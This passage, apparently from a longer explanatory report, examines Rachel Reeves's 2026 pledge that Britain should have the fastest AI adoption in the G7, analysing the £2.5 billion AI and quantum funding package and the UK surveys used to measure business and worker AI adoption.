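# Rachel Reeves's pledge of the fastest AI adoption in the G7 and the £2.5 billion for AI and quantum computing

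## The lecture of March 2026 and its background

On 17 March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), said she wanted Britain to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster than any other country in the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US). AI adoption means firms, workers or public bodies using AI tools in their ordinary work, rather than building AI. On the same day the government announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum computing.

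Reeves made the pledge in the Mais lecture, an annual address to the bankers, economists and officials of the City of London. Bayes Business School, part of City St George's, University of London, hosts the lecture, which dates from 1978 and honours Lord Mais, a former Lord Mayor of the City, according to the school's *Mais Lecture Series*. Politicians have often used it to set out an economic doctrine, as Nigel Lawson did in 1984, Gordon Brown in 1999 and Rishi Sunak in 2022. Reeves, a Leeds MP who began her career at the Bank of England, first gave the lecture in March 2024 as the opposition's finance spokesperson. A few months later Labour won the general election and she became the first female Chancellor. She is the first person to have given the lecture twice, according to Mahony's *Chancellor unveils new approach to Europe and AI at Bayes*, the university's own account of the event.

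Reeves (2026) stated the pledge as a wish in *Mais Lecture 2026*, saying "We want Britain to achieve the fastest rate of AI adoption" in the G7. The UK government had stated it as a forecast in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, a press release issued before she spoke, which said the UK "will see the fastest adoption". The £2.5 billion total also comes from the release and consists of £500 million for British AI companies and £2 billion for quantum technology.

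### The diagnosis: weak productivity and low investment

Reeves's case for AI started from productivity, which is output per hour worked or per worker. Economists often measure output as gross value added (GVA), the value of what an economy produces minus the inputs used up in producing it. GVA is close to GDP. According to the Productivity Institute's *Q2 2026* (2026), UK GVA grew by 1.2% and hours worked by 0.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so output per hour rose by 0.7% (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding). Over long periods, wages tend to follow productivity. Allas and Zenghelis point out in *Mind the capital gap* that real wages grew by an average of 33% a decade between 1970 and 2007 but have been flat since the 2008 financial crisis.

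In the lecture Reeves said that the UK had suffered the sharpest slowdown in productivity growth of any G7 economy since that crisis. The figures do show a severe slowdown. *Is UK productivity growth low?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, puts growth in output per hour in the market sector at 2.5% a year in 1998–2007, 0.3% in 2008–19 and 0.7% since 2020. For the whole economy, the Resolution Foundation's *Growing UK-US productivity divide driven by far more than shale gas* gives 0.6% a year during the 2010s, the second-lowest rate in the G7 after Italy's. Italy's lower rate does not contradict Reeves, because a slowdown is measured against a country's own past growth, and Italian productivity was already growing slowly before 2008. The Economics Observatory's *What policies could kick start economic growth in the UK?* puts British productivity 26% below its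 1979–2007 trend.

The cause is harder to establish. Reeves said that the "major reason" was low investment, and that the UK had been at the bottom of the G7 for public and private investment combined for most of three decades. Allas and Zenghelis support her, calculating that British workers have a third less capital (equipment, buildings, software and the like) per hour worked than their counterparts abroad. *The UK's capital gap* (2025), a paper from the same research institute, also attributes much of the weakness to persistently low investment. The Economics Observatory names two root causes, low investment and weak business dynamism (too few new firms grow and displace less productive ones).

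Martin (2025), however, reviewed the research in *The UK Productivity Slowdown* and found "still little consensus" on what happened. He also argues that underlying growth began to slow before 2008, but unusually fast growth in finance hid this in the 2007 figures. If he is right, the crisis and the austerity that followed cannot fully explain the slowdown. Reeves herself was more cautious two years earlier, when she said in *Rachel Reeves Mais Lecture 2024* (Reeves, 2024) that there was "no single cause" and cited the economist Jonathan Haskel's finding that a slowdown in total factor productivity drove the weakness of the 2010s. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. It reflects better technology, management and use of what firms already have.

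If British workers mainly lack capital, the country needs more investment of every kind, and the AI pledge meets only part of that need. If firms mainly make poor use of the people and equipment they have, AI addresses the weakness more directly, because it can change how work is done. In 2026 Reeves partly reconciled the two accounts by defining investment broadly, to include intangible investment and the discovery and application of new ideas.

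Productivity was also changing as Reeves spoke. In August 2026 the Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* (2026) reported a broad-based recovery, though there were some problems with the official figures. Falling response rates had damaged the survey statisticians use to estimate hours worked, and the ONS (2026), the national statistics office, was recommending estimates from payroll tax records instead.

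### Securonomics and the three "big choices"

Reeves blamed the low investment on three policy failures. First, governments had believed that the state should leave markets alone. Second, they had let growth depend on a few places. Third, after 2010 they had cut public investment while borrowing was cheap, and then added the trade barriers and uncertainty of Brexit. She argued that the passive state had become a centralised regulator rather than a small state, and that it was poor at building things and readily obstructed them.

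Reeves calls her remedy "securonomics". She had explained it at length in the 2024 lecture, placing it alongside the "productivist paradigm" of the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik and the "modern supply side economics" of Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary. Its premise is that the effects of pandemics, wars and energy crises now spread quickly through global supply chains, so a country that chooses suppliers only on price will keep suffering shocks. Under securonomics, the state therefore takes an interest in where things are made and who makes them. It chooses sectors to support, takes on some of the risk of new industries and uses its spending to create markets that private investors can then enter. Reeves denied that this amounted to protectionism.

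In 2026 she grouped the policies that follow from this under stability, investment and reform. She had raised taxes in the name of stability. On investment, she had changed the fiscal rules to count the financial benefits of public investment as well as its costs, which she said made room for more than £120 billion of extra investment over the parliament. Reform covered planning law, energy, access to capital and the labour market. In *Labour's Economic Strategy*, a response to the 2024 lecture, the historian Aled Davies saw the weak point as political, because Labour would have to keep public support until its gradual policies began to take effect.

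Reeves then named three "big choices", the areas where she thought government action could make the most difference over the coming decade: regional growth, AI and innovation, and closer ties with the EU.

Reeves said that raising productivity in the city regions of northern England to the national average would make the economy £40 billion bigger. She offered £2.3 billion for investment funds controlled by regional leaders and promised a plan to give them a share of national taxes. She also proposed following EU rules in more parts of the single market wherever that served the national interest, with separate British rules as the exception. The government ruled out a return to free movement of people, as Paterson (2026) reported in *Rachel Reeves targets AI and EU in economic growth plan*.

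### The four parts of the AI strategy

The AI strategy began with computing power, or "compute", which means the data centres and specialised chips that AI models run on. Reeves wanted enough of it in Britain to protect sensitive data, withstand global shocks and support the use of AI at home, but she said that data centres were "not an end in themselves".

Reeves next discussed competing in fields where Britain is already strong, and gave AI applications, AI chip design and cyber security as examples. She said Britain could not own every layer of the technology and should seek a "sovereign edge" rather than build a "sovereign wall". Most of the policies in the speech fall under this heading, including the £500 million Sovereign AI unit, limits on the contract clauses that stop workers from moving to a rival firm, and a promise to buy up to £1 billion of quantum computers from the first UK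 companies to make them at commercial scale. Reeves also announced a law for "Growth Labs", which would let the government temporarily suspend or amend regulations so that firms could test new products.

The third part was about adoption and included the G7 pledge, which is a single sentence. To support the pledge, Reeves cited the government's strategy for AI in science, money for local firms in the AI Growth Zones (areas the government has designated for data centres), and uses of AI in hospitals, schools and social care. She also promised a summit on adoption later in the year.

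Reeves called the last part, on jobs and skills, the most important. She repeated an ambition to train up to ten million workers in AI skills and announced an AI Economics Institute to monitor AI's effects on productivity and the labour market.

The strategy rests on two economic ideas. Reeves described AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads into most industries and changes how each works, as steam power and electricity did. She also called it an "invention in the very method of invention", because researchers can use it to make other discoveries. One example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins. A biologist who once needed months of laboratory work to learn a protein's shape can now start from a prediction and move on to designing a drug.

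The two ideas imply different gains. When an accountancy firm uses AI to draft its reports, it produces more with the same staff, but there is no further gain once every such firm has done so. When AI speeds up research, new products and methods arrive more often, and growth could stay higher for as long as that lasts. The pledge rests mostly on the general-purpose argument, since it concerns use across the economy, and a country can use such a technology widely without having invented it.

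### Where the pledge came from

Another minister, Liz Kendall, had made that argument seven weeks earlier. She ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then in charge of AI policy. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026), given on 28 January, she said that Britain should not try to outbuild the US or China in data centres. She argued that the countries that gained most from past technological revolutions were those that adopted the new technology "the broadest and the deepest", so the ambition was to make Britain the G7's fastest adopter of AI. The regulatory news service MLex treated the goal as new that day, in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026).

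Both speeches build on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford drew up at the request of Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle. The plan, published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations under three goals: to lay the foundations in computing power, data and skills; to push adoption across the economy; and to have Britain make advanced AI as well as use it. It contains much of Reeves's strategy, including the idea of the state as an early customer for new technology. But the balance was different, since most of the chapter on adoption dealt with the public sector and only three recommendations addressed the barriers facing private firms. Clifford also compared Britain with the G7, but on economic growth rather than AI adoption.

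A year later the government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met 38 of the 50 actions. Kendall repeated the new ambition in her foreword to the report. Neither she nor Reeves said in January or March when Britain should become the fastest adopter, or which measure of adoption they would use to judge this.

### Events after the lecture

Four months after the lecture, Reeves was out of office. The main dates of 2026 are these:

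- 17 March: Reeves gives the Mais lecture.
- 16 April: Kendall launches the Sovereign AI unit at Wayve, a British maker of software for self-driving cars (Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*).
- 8 June: ministers and business leaders meet at the Science Museum in London for the AI Adoption Summit (Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). Reeves repeats the pledge there (Reeves, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*).
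- 20 July: Keir Starmer resigns as prime minister and Andy Burnham succeeds him. Burnham appoints John Healey as Chancellor, and Reeves leaves the government (Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026)). Healey had earlier resigned as defence secretary after disagreements over defence spending (Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026)).
- October: the Budget, at which Reeves had promised to publish her plan for sharing national taxes with the regions.

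Burnham also broke up DSIT, so documents from before and after July 2026 often name different bodies as responsible for the same policy. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the new arrangement. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister drives the overall strategy. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), with responsibility for research and young technology firms. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, which regained "Digital" in its title. A day earlier, when Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*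 (2026) appeared, it was still unclear where the Government Digital Service would go. The Cabinet Office did not say which department would lead on AI adoption by private firms, on which the G7 pledge largely depends.

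## What the £2.5 billion pays for

The £2.5 billion has three parts. The Sovereign AI unit, which invests in British AI companies and gives them computing power, receives £500 million. Over £1 billion pays for research, skills and facilities in quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of atoms and smaller particles to compute, measure and communicate. The government has set aside up to £1 billion more to buy large quantum computers through its ProQure programme. Quantum technology therefore accounts for four-fifths of the money, although the headline of the government's announcement was about AI adoption.

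| Part of the package | Sum | When the money falls due | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI unit | £500 million | by 2029–30 | June 2025 |
| Quantum research, skills and facilities | over £1 billion | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | December 2025, about half of it in June 2025 |
| Purchase of large quantum computers | up to £1 billion | after 2030 | March 2026 |

Ministers were inconsistent about whether the sums were fixed amounts or maximums. In the press release that carried the G7 pledge, the government promised "a record £2 billion" for quantum. In her statement to Parliament the same day, which appears in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), Reeves called it a commitment "worth up to £2 billion" and spread it "over the next decade". The £500 million for AI had also been "up to £500 million" when the UK government reported on its AI plan in January. Departments have planned to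 spend about £1.5 billion of the total by 2030, though part of that is also a maximum. The remaining £1 billion depends on whether companies can build the machines.

### How much was new

The government had already announced most of the £2.5 billion. On the eve of the lecture, Schomberg (2026) reported in *UK’s Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement* that, according to the finance ministry, £1 billion of the quantum plan was previously announced spending. He added that the government had announced the Sovereign AI fund the year before. Together, these make up 60% of the £2.5 billion.

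The £500 million goes back to the Spending Review of June 2025, in which Reeves set departments' budgets for several years ahead. The trade body techUK recorded the allocation that summer in *Industrial Strategy 2025*. The money was probably part of the £2 billion that the government committed at the Spending Review to carry out its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government's *Tech innovators backed to set up and scale up in Britain* reports that commitment, and a summary by Hampshire County Council (2025) lists the Sovereign AI unit among its uses. By January 2026 the unit had put £8 million into a data project for drug discovery, and the government had said the unit's next phase would begin in April. The fund's size, purpose and launch month were all known before Reeves spoke.

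The quantum research money was almost certainly promised earlier too. In June 2025 the government promised £670 million for quantum computing. More than £500 million of this was for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to techUK's *How the UK is backing quantum* (2025). The "over £500 million" for quantum computing in the March announcement covers the same four years.

In December 2025 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, published a budget that allocated £1,013 million to quantum technologies over those years. WiredGov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (2026) identifies the "more than £1 billion" announced in March as this UKRI money. Lord Vallance, the science minister, had used the figure in the House of Lords three weeks before the lecture, according to the debate transcript on Parallel Parliament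 (2026).

The only large new promise is therefore to spend up to £1 billion on quantum computers. Kendall (2026) described it to Parliament as the first commitment of its kind in the world. The policy is new, but the government did not increase departments' budgets to pay for it. Reeves told Parliament that all the day's announcements were "funded from within existing departmental budgets" for the current spending review period. Her two exceptions, the investment funds for city regions and extra money for development around Oxford and Cambridge, are unrelated to AI or quantum technology.

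UKRI had already published a total for quantum technology, split only by broad purpose. The March announcement repeated that funding, but the laboratories and companies that will receive it also learned how much would go to computing, networking and sensing.

### The overlapping quantum lines

The DSIT press release *UK's "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs* breaks down the research money. Two lines in the breakdown are for sensing, meaning instruments that use quantum effects to make very fine measurements. Researchers at University College London, for example, are exploring wearable brain scanners for people with epilepsy.

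| Purpose | Sum over four years |
|---|---|
| Quantum computing | over £500 million |
| Sensing and navigation, with the skills and infrastructure to bring them to market | over £400 million |
| Quantum sensing and navigation | £205 million |
| Quantum networking | £125 million |
| Infrastructure | £90 million |
| Skills and commercialisation programmes | £20 million |
| Five National Quantum Research Hubs | £13.8 million |

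The lines add up to about £1.35 billion, a third more than the £1,013 million in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Unless about £340 million comes from another budget, the government has counted part of the money twice.

The government did not say which lines contain others, but the "over £400 million" line may be the total of three others. The £205 million for sensing and navigation, the £125 million for networking and the £90 million for infrastructure add up to £420 million. If so, the whole list comes to about £950 million. Most of the rest could be the amount above £500 million in the "over £500 million" line, along with support for the Quantum Software Lab in Edinburgh, for which the government gave no figure.

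This is an inference, and the release does not fully support it, because its description of the £400 million line leaves out networking. But counting networking separately fits the budget less well, because the computing, £400 million and networking lines would then total at least £1,025 million before any money for the research hubs.

For skills, the release with the G7 pledge lists £12 million for a centre to teach researchers how to commercialise their work, while DSIT lists £20 million for "skills and commercialisation programmes". The larger figure presumably includes the smaller one.

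### When the money falls due

UKRI plans to spend £169 million on quantum technologies in 2026–27, £249 million in 2027–28, £297 million in 2028–29 and £298 million in 2029–30. Nearly three-fifths of the money comes in the last two years. UKRI says its budgets are a guide, and that the sums for digital technologies may change as it settles its plans. The government has published a total for the Sovereign AI unit but no comparable yearly figures.

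The £1 billion for quantum computers comes later. ProQure began with a competition that ran from 27 March to 29 May 2026. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business innovation, expected to award up to ten contracts of up to £14 million each, for projects lasting 18 to 24 months, according to its *Contracts for Innovation* (2026). This phase therefore costs at most £140 million. It pays companies to develop and test prototypes, and the government does not buy a machine. Innovate UK describes the "up to £1 billion" as the available budget for a future purchase "beyond 2030", which the early phases will help to plan. Because the competition is separate from that purchase, its cost probably comes out of the research money, although the government has not said so.

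Existing budgets do not cover a purchase after 2030. According to Royce's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), a summary by a materials research institute, the 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets to 2028–29 and investment budgets to 2029–30. Reeves's assurance that existing budgets would cover the announcements applied only to that period. Whoever is Chancellor at the next spending review will apparently have to find most of the £1 billion, and a general election is due before the purchase begins. A company deciding now whether to build a factory has to judge how likely a future government is to keep the promise.

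### The claim of a record

The government called both the £2.5 billion package and its £2 billion quantum part a "record". This is doubtful as a description of what governments have promised. In December 2025 UKRI allocated £2.6 billion to the same two fields in a single document, with £1,584 million for AI and £1,013 million for quantum technologies. The March package includes that quantum allocation but not the AI allocation.

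The previous Conservative government had promised more for quantum technology alone. Its 2023 National Quantum Strategy committed £2.5 billion over ten years, according to *UK National Quantum Strategy published*, a notice from QCS Hub, a university research group in the field. Spread evenly, that would be £250 million a year. UKRI's current quantum budget averages £253 million a year, which is worth less after inflation. Even with the extra £1 billion for machines, the new total is £2 billion over a decade, still less than the £2.5 billion promised in 2023. Ministers did not mention the earlier promise in either press release of 17 March.

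The national quantum programme, which began in 2014, had received a little more than £1 billion of public money by March 2026. UKRI now plans to spend about as much in four years, which would raise annual public spending on quantum research to roughly three times its past average.

### The size of the sums

The package is small compared with the state's total spending on research. The government plans to invest £86 billion in research and development over the four years to 2029–30, or £21.5 billion a year. Quantum technologies, at £253 million a year, make up 1.2% of this. If the Sovereign AI unit spends its £500 million evenly over the same period, it adds £125 million a year, raising the share to 1.8%. These figures exclude the quantum computers, which the government does not expect to buy before 2030. Dividing the headline £2.5 billion by four would give £625 million a year, far more than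 the government plans to spend on the package annually before then.

Private investors put much more money into British AI companies than the state does. Reeves said in the lecture that UK AI start-ups had raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, about 48 times what the Sovereign AI unit could invest in an average year. One British company, Ineffable, raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), a progress report from June. That is more than the unit's entire fund. The unit can help a young company that needs a few million pounds or access to computing power, but it cannot finance a rival to the largest American AI developers.

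Public money matters more in quantum computing, where private funding is scarcer. Oxford Quantum Circuits, a British maker of quantum computers, raised £260 million, which the UK government described as the largest round of its type in the industry anywhere in the world. UKRI will spend almost that much on quantum technologies in an average year. The state also supports these companies outside the package through the British Business Bank, which it owns. The bank provided £100 million of that round and put another £40 million into a competitor, Quantum Motion.

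Other G7 governments have made promises on a similar scale. In January 2021, France announced a national quantum plan worth €1.8 billion over five years. About €1 billion of that was to come from the state, or €200 million a year, which is somewhat less than UKRI's yearly average. Germany set out a larger plan in April 2023, worth about €3 billion up to 2026. These totals are only roughly comparable, because the French one includes private and EU money and the German one includes the budgets of research institutes. Still, by these figures, British spending on quantum research is within the normal range for a large European economy. The British plan differs mainly in its promise to buy finished machines.

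### Who receives the money

None of the published lines pays an ordinary firm, such as a haulier or a law practice, to start using AI. The Sovereign AI unit supports companies that build AI. The quantum money goes to researchers, companies that make quantum devices, and the training and facilities they need. Part of the computing line will help companies develop new uses in pharmaceuticals, finance and energy. This is the closest thing to support for adoption, but the uses are for quantum computers. Businesses, scientists and public bodies will also be able to use the machines that the government buys, some time in the 2030s.

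When Reeves discussed adoption in the lecture, she did not mention any part of the £2.5 billion. She cited the money for the AI Growth Zones, which the UK government had put in January at £5 million for each of five zones. The total of £25 million is equal to 1% of the £2.5 billion. She gave no figure for the adoption summit or the regulatory reforms. In its June progress report, the government listed a commitment of over £200 million for AI adoption separately from the Sovereign AI and quantum money.

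Money for AI builders could still raise adoption indirectly. If the Sovereign AI unit backs a company whose product suits British hospitals or accountants better than existing products, some of them may start using AI. But British firms can already buy AI tools from American suppliers, so the unit would raise adoption only where its companies offer something those suppliers lack. The first company it bought shares in, Callosum, works on the computing infrastructure that AI models run on and does not sell tools to offices.

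## What AI adoption means and how UK surveys measure it

Ministers did not specify a measure of adoption when they made the G7 pledge, so anyone checking it has to choose one, and the choice makes a large difference. The share of British small businesses that use AI regularly is 21% in one 2026 survey and 88% in another. In the two main official surveys, the share of businesses using any AI is about a third.

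Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from how researchers design their surveys. They can count businesses or workers, and any use of AI or only regular use. They also decide which technologies to treat as AI, and which business sizes and industries to include.

Adoption can also be measured by breadth or depth. Breadth is the share of businesses or workers that use any AI, and depth is how much of their work AI does. A solicitors' office where one partner sometimes uses a chatbot to shorten an email adds as much to breadth as an office that drafts every contract with AI. Kendall's argument in January 2026 was about both. In June the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* also included the phrase "deep AI adoption". But most published figures measure breadth.

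### How many businesses use AI

ONS asks about AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey (BICS), a voluntary fortnightly survey. Among businesses with 10 or more employees, ONS found that the share using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. In the June round, 38,637 businesses replied, 26.7% of those asked. That is a low response rate, but BICS also covers prices, trade and staffing, so interest in AI probably has little influence on who replies.

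ONS gives businesses a list of AI technologies and counts a business as a user if it reports any of them. In June 2026, 18% of businesses with 10 or more employees used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Smaller shares used AI to make images and other visual content (16%), machine learning to process data (12%) or images (6%), robotics (2%) and other AI technologies (2%). If ONS counted only language models, its adoption figure would be about half as high.

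An American example shows how much the wording of a survey question matters. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the results by firm size. In September 2025, under the old question, the share of firms that reported using AI ranged from 7% to 13% across the size groups. The new series began at a higher level for every group in February 2026, and Willison marked the two series as not comparable.

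The adoption rate also depends on the size of the businesses counted. In BICS, 28% of businesses with fewer than 10 employees used AI in June 2026, against 49% of those with 250 or more. The headline figure of 35% leaves out businesses with fewer than 10 employees because each one that replies represents many others, so a few unusual answers can shift the total. But most British businesses are that small, so a figure for businesses of every size would be much nearer to 28% than to 35%.

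Adoption varies even more between industries, from 58% in information and communication to 13% in construction. BICS does not cover finance and insurance, farming, energy supply, public administration, or state schools and hospitals. Including banks and insurers would raise the overall adoption rate, because they use AI more than most businesses, but including farms would probably lower it.

The government has its own survey solely about AI. For the first round, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, two research firms telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They spoke for about 20 minutes to the person responsible for technology at each business, and weighted the answers to match the actual mix of business sizes and industries. They found that 16% of businesses used at least one AI technology. The share was 14% among the smallest businesses,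 23% among mid-sized ones and 36% among large ones.

The second round consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). By then the share of businesses using AI had doubled to 32% (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026), and among larger firms it was 52%. The information and communication sector again had the highest share, at 61%, followed by real estate at 45%.

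Only 5% of businesses in the 2025 survey said they planned to adopt AI, but the share using it rose by 16 percentage points within a year. If the two samples are comparable, most of the new users had no plans to adopt AI at the time of the first survey. Many may have considered AI irrelevant to their organisation, since the share of businesses saying this fell from 51% to 38%.

The two official surveys now show roughly the same level of adoption, but they differ more on how fast it has grown. ONS describes the rise in BICS as steady. A straight line between its 2023 and 2026 figures would put adoption at about 25% in spring 2025, when DSIT's survey found 16%, and at about 32% during the second round of DSIT's survey. By that rough estimate, adoption grew by a little under a third over the year, while DSIT's survey shows it doubling.

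The government survey includes businesses with five to nine employees, which BICS excludes from its headline figure. That could explain why the government survey found lower adoption in 2025, but not why the gap then closed. Perhaps small businesses caught up quickly, or managers became more willing to describe a chatbot as something their business uses. The disagreement complicates a pledge about the "fastest rate" of adoption because the rate depends on which survey is used.

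Neither survey can yet show whether the pledge has had an effect. Reeves gave the lecture on 17 March 2026, about two-thirds of the way through the interviewing period for the second government survey, and none of the policies she announced could have changed much by 21 April. The 32% is therefore a baseline for measuring later progress. The June BICS figure comes only three months after the lecture, and nearly all of the rise since 2023 must have happened before she gave it.

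### Businesses and the people who work in them

Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of businesses. Between May and June 2026, 55% of working people in Great Britain told ONS that they used AI for work or education, compared with the 35% of businesses in BICS.

Part of the gap between the figures for businesses and workers comes from how the surveys count. If a town has nine shops that employ five people each and do not use AI, and one company that employs 500 people, 300 of whom use it, then only 10% of businesses use AI but 55% of workers do. A survey of businesses counts the large company once, while a survey of workers reaches its staff in proportion to their number. Large businesses are the most likely to use AI, so this raises the figure for workers.

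Another part is shadow AI, which is the use of AI tools without managers' knowledge, such as when an employee pastes a report into a free chatbot. DSIT acknowledged that its 2025 survey could not detect this, because the interviewers spoke only to the person in charge of technology. The ONS also suggests that employees may be using AI tools independently of their firms.

The questions also differ in the people and uses they cover. The 55% includes self-employed people, anyone who uses AI for a course of study, and nurses, teachers and bank staff, whose employers are mostly outside BICS. Narrower questions about AI use on the job produce a lower figure. ONS cites survey-based research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that puts it at around 36% of UK workers.

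Survey results also depend on who answers for the business. ONS notes that 71% of UK firms reported using AI in a survey of senior executives, about twice the BICS figure. An executive may know of one team using AI and answer yes for the whole company. A high adoption figure can also involve little use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports the executive survey, found that participants across four countries used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

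Reeves justified the pledge by its effect on national productivity. For that purpose, counting the workers who use AI has an advantage over counting businesses, because it gives a large employer more weight than a corner shop. But it is a poor measure of whether a business has changed how it operates. If employees use AI privately to finish their own tasks sooner, their employer cannot reorganise the work around it.

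### Occasional and regular use

A single survey can produce very different adoption rates, depending on how much use counts. Enterprise Nation, a membership organisation for small businesses, commissioned an online survey of 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees in May 2026. Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026) contains four figures that could each pass for the adoption rate:

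| What counts as adoption | Share of small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|
| Access to an AI chat tool | 50% |
| Any use of AI, including now and then | 39% |
| Regular use | 21% |
| AI built into daily work across the business | 6% |

(One sentence in the report gives 39% as the share of firms that do not use AI, but the other figures show that it is the share that do.)

Enterprise Nation compared these results with the government's 2025 figure of 16% and concluded that roughly a fifth of firms used AI in a meaningful way. But the second government survey, carried out shortly before Enterprise Nation's, found 32%, which is closer to Enterprise Nation's figure for any use than to its figure for regular use.

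Five months later, a survey by Intuit, which sells the accounting program QuickBooks, produced results that look quite different. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 88% of British small businesses used AI regularly, up from 68% a year earlier, and 48% used it every day, up from 30%. Intuit surveyed 1,004 owners and decision-makers at businesses with up to 100 employees.

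The five months between the surveys explain little of the difference between 21% and 88%. Regular use in Intuit's surveys rose by 20 points in a year, equivalent to about eight points over five months.

Firm size does not explain the gap between the Enterprise Nation and Intuit figures either. Enterprise Nation's sample includes one-person businesses, of which only 34% use AI. But even among its largest firms, those with 50 to 249 staff, 68% use AI at all, well below Intuit's figure for regular use.

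A third possibility is that Intuit mostly reached businesses that already rely on software. In Enterprise Nation's survey, 71% of firms use accounting or bookkeeping software. Even if that group included every firm that regularly uses AI, those firms would make up only 30% of it.

Most of the gap must therefore come from some other difference in who took part, or from how they understood "AI" and "regularly". Accounting programs increasingly use AI to sort transactions or draft payment reminders. An owner who counts those features can truthfully report regular use without ever opening a chatbot, while another with the same program might say the business does not use AI.

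Intuit's *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) also used anonymised payment records, which depend less on what owners mean by AI, and found that roughly one in ten businesses in each of its markets paid for standalone AI tools. That is a minimum for adoption, because the records miss free tools and AI features inside other software. In BICS, free software is the most common source of AI in manufacturing, retail and hospitality. But a business that depended heavily on AI would probably pay for some of it, so the payment records suggest that much of the use behind the 88% is light.

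Both surveys have sponsors who could benefit from the results. Google, Sage, Dell and Square supported Enterprise Nation's research, along with a programme that helps small firms adopt technology and could cite low adoption as a reason for its work. High adoption is good publicity for Intuit, which puts AI into its products. The official surveys are a safer guide to the level of use among small businesses because they start from broad lists of businesses, while Enterprise Nation drew on people who had signed up to answer online surveys and are presumably more comfortable with technology than most. Intuit's results are more useful as evidence of the trend, and like the official surveys they show use growing quickly.

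### How deeply businesses use AI

For most of the period since 2023, the only BICS indicator of how deeply firms used AI was the number of AI technologies each user reported. The average rose from about 1.4 to 1.6. ONS concluded that adoption had been "relatively shallow" and that AI had probably transformed few of the firms using it.

The number of technologies a business uses is a weak measure of AI adoption, as the ONS partly concedes. A café that has tried a chatbot and an image generator for its menu scores higher than a law firm that uses one language model for all its research and drafting. The average could stay flat for years while businesses came to rely on language models for much more of their work.

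In June 2026 the ONS began to ask directly how deeply businesses use AI. Of the AI users with 10 or more employees, only 10% said they used it extensively. Since 35% of businesses use AI at all, about 3.5% of businesses of that size use it extensively.

Among businesses that use AI, 17% of the smallest use it extensively, compared with 9% of the largest. Extensive users make up about 5% of all businesses with fewer than 10 employees and about 4% of those with 250 or more, even though the large ones are far more likely to use some AI. In a business of three people, one enthusiast can change how most of the work is done. Large businesses were much more likely to say they did not know how extensively they used AI, so their true figure could be higher.

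The government survey measures depth in other ways, including how often businesses use AI and what share of their staff use it. In 2025, 53% of the businesses using AI said they used it constantly, and another 27% at least once a week. But frequent use isn't always widespread, since a business can be a constant user because one marketing assistant has a chatbot open all day. On average, only 30% of staff at these businesses used AI. If the other 84% of businesses had no users, the average across all businesses was about 5% of staff, though shadow AI would raise that figure.

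Businesses also differ in the type of AI they use. In 2025, 85% of the businesses using AI used it to handle or write text, and 7% used agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Ingham, most use in 2026 still involved simple tools, above all for writing text, and administration was the most common purpose. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption as study finds half of SMEs using AI* describes a separate study of small and medium-sized firms, in which about half used AI but only one in ten were adopting bespoke AI rather than generic tools.

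Ingham also reports that only 14% of businesses in the 2026 government survey considered AI of high or critical importance to their operations. It is unclear whether this is a share of all businesses or only of those that use AI, but the second is more likely because the question is in the survey's section on AI's effects, which mainly concerns businesses that already use it. In that case, between 4% and 5% of all businesses consider AI this important, close to the figure for extensive use in BICS. If the 14% instead covers all businesses, more than two-fifths of users consider AI this important, which would suggest fairly deep adoption.

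These newer BICS figures do not yet show a trend. ONS calls the answers on extensive use early indications and expects later rounds to make them clearer. It is also considering how to measure AI's place in business processes, including work done by AI agents, and aims to settle its priorities by March 2027. Until then, the government would have to rely mainly on its own telephone survey to show that British firms were using AI more deeply.

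## How the UK compares with the rest of the G7

In the surveys that put the same questions to people in several G7 countries, excluding Canada and Japan, the US has the highest AI adoption and the UK the second highest. The government does not appear to have published a metric, baseline or deadline for the pledge, so there is no official standard for judging whether the UK has overtaken any other country.

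### The search for an official measure

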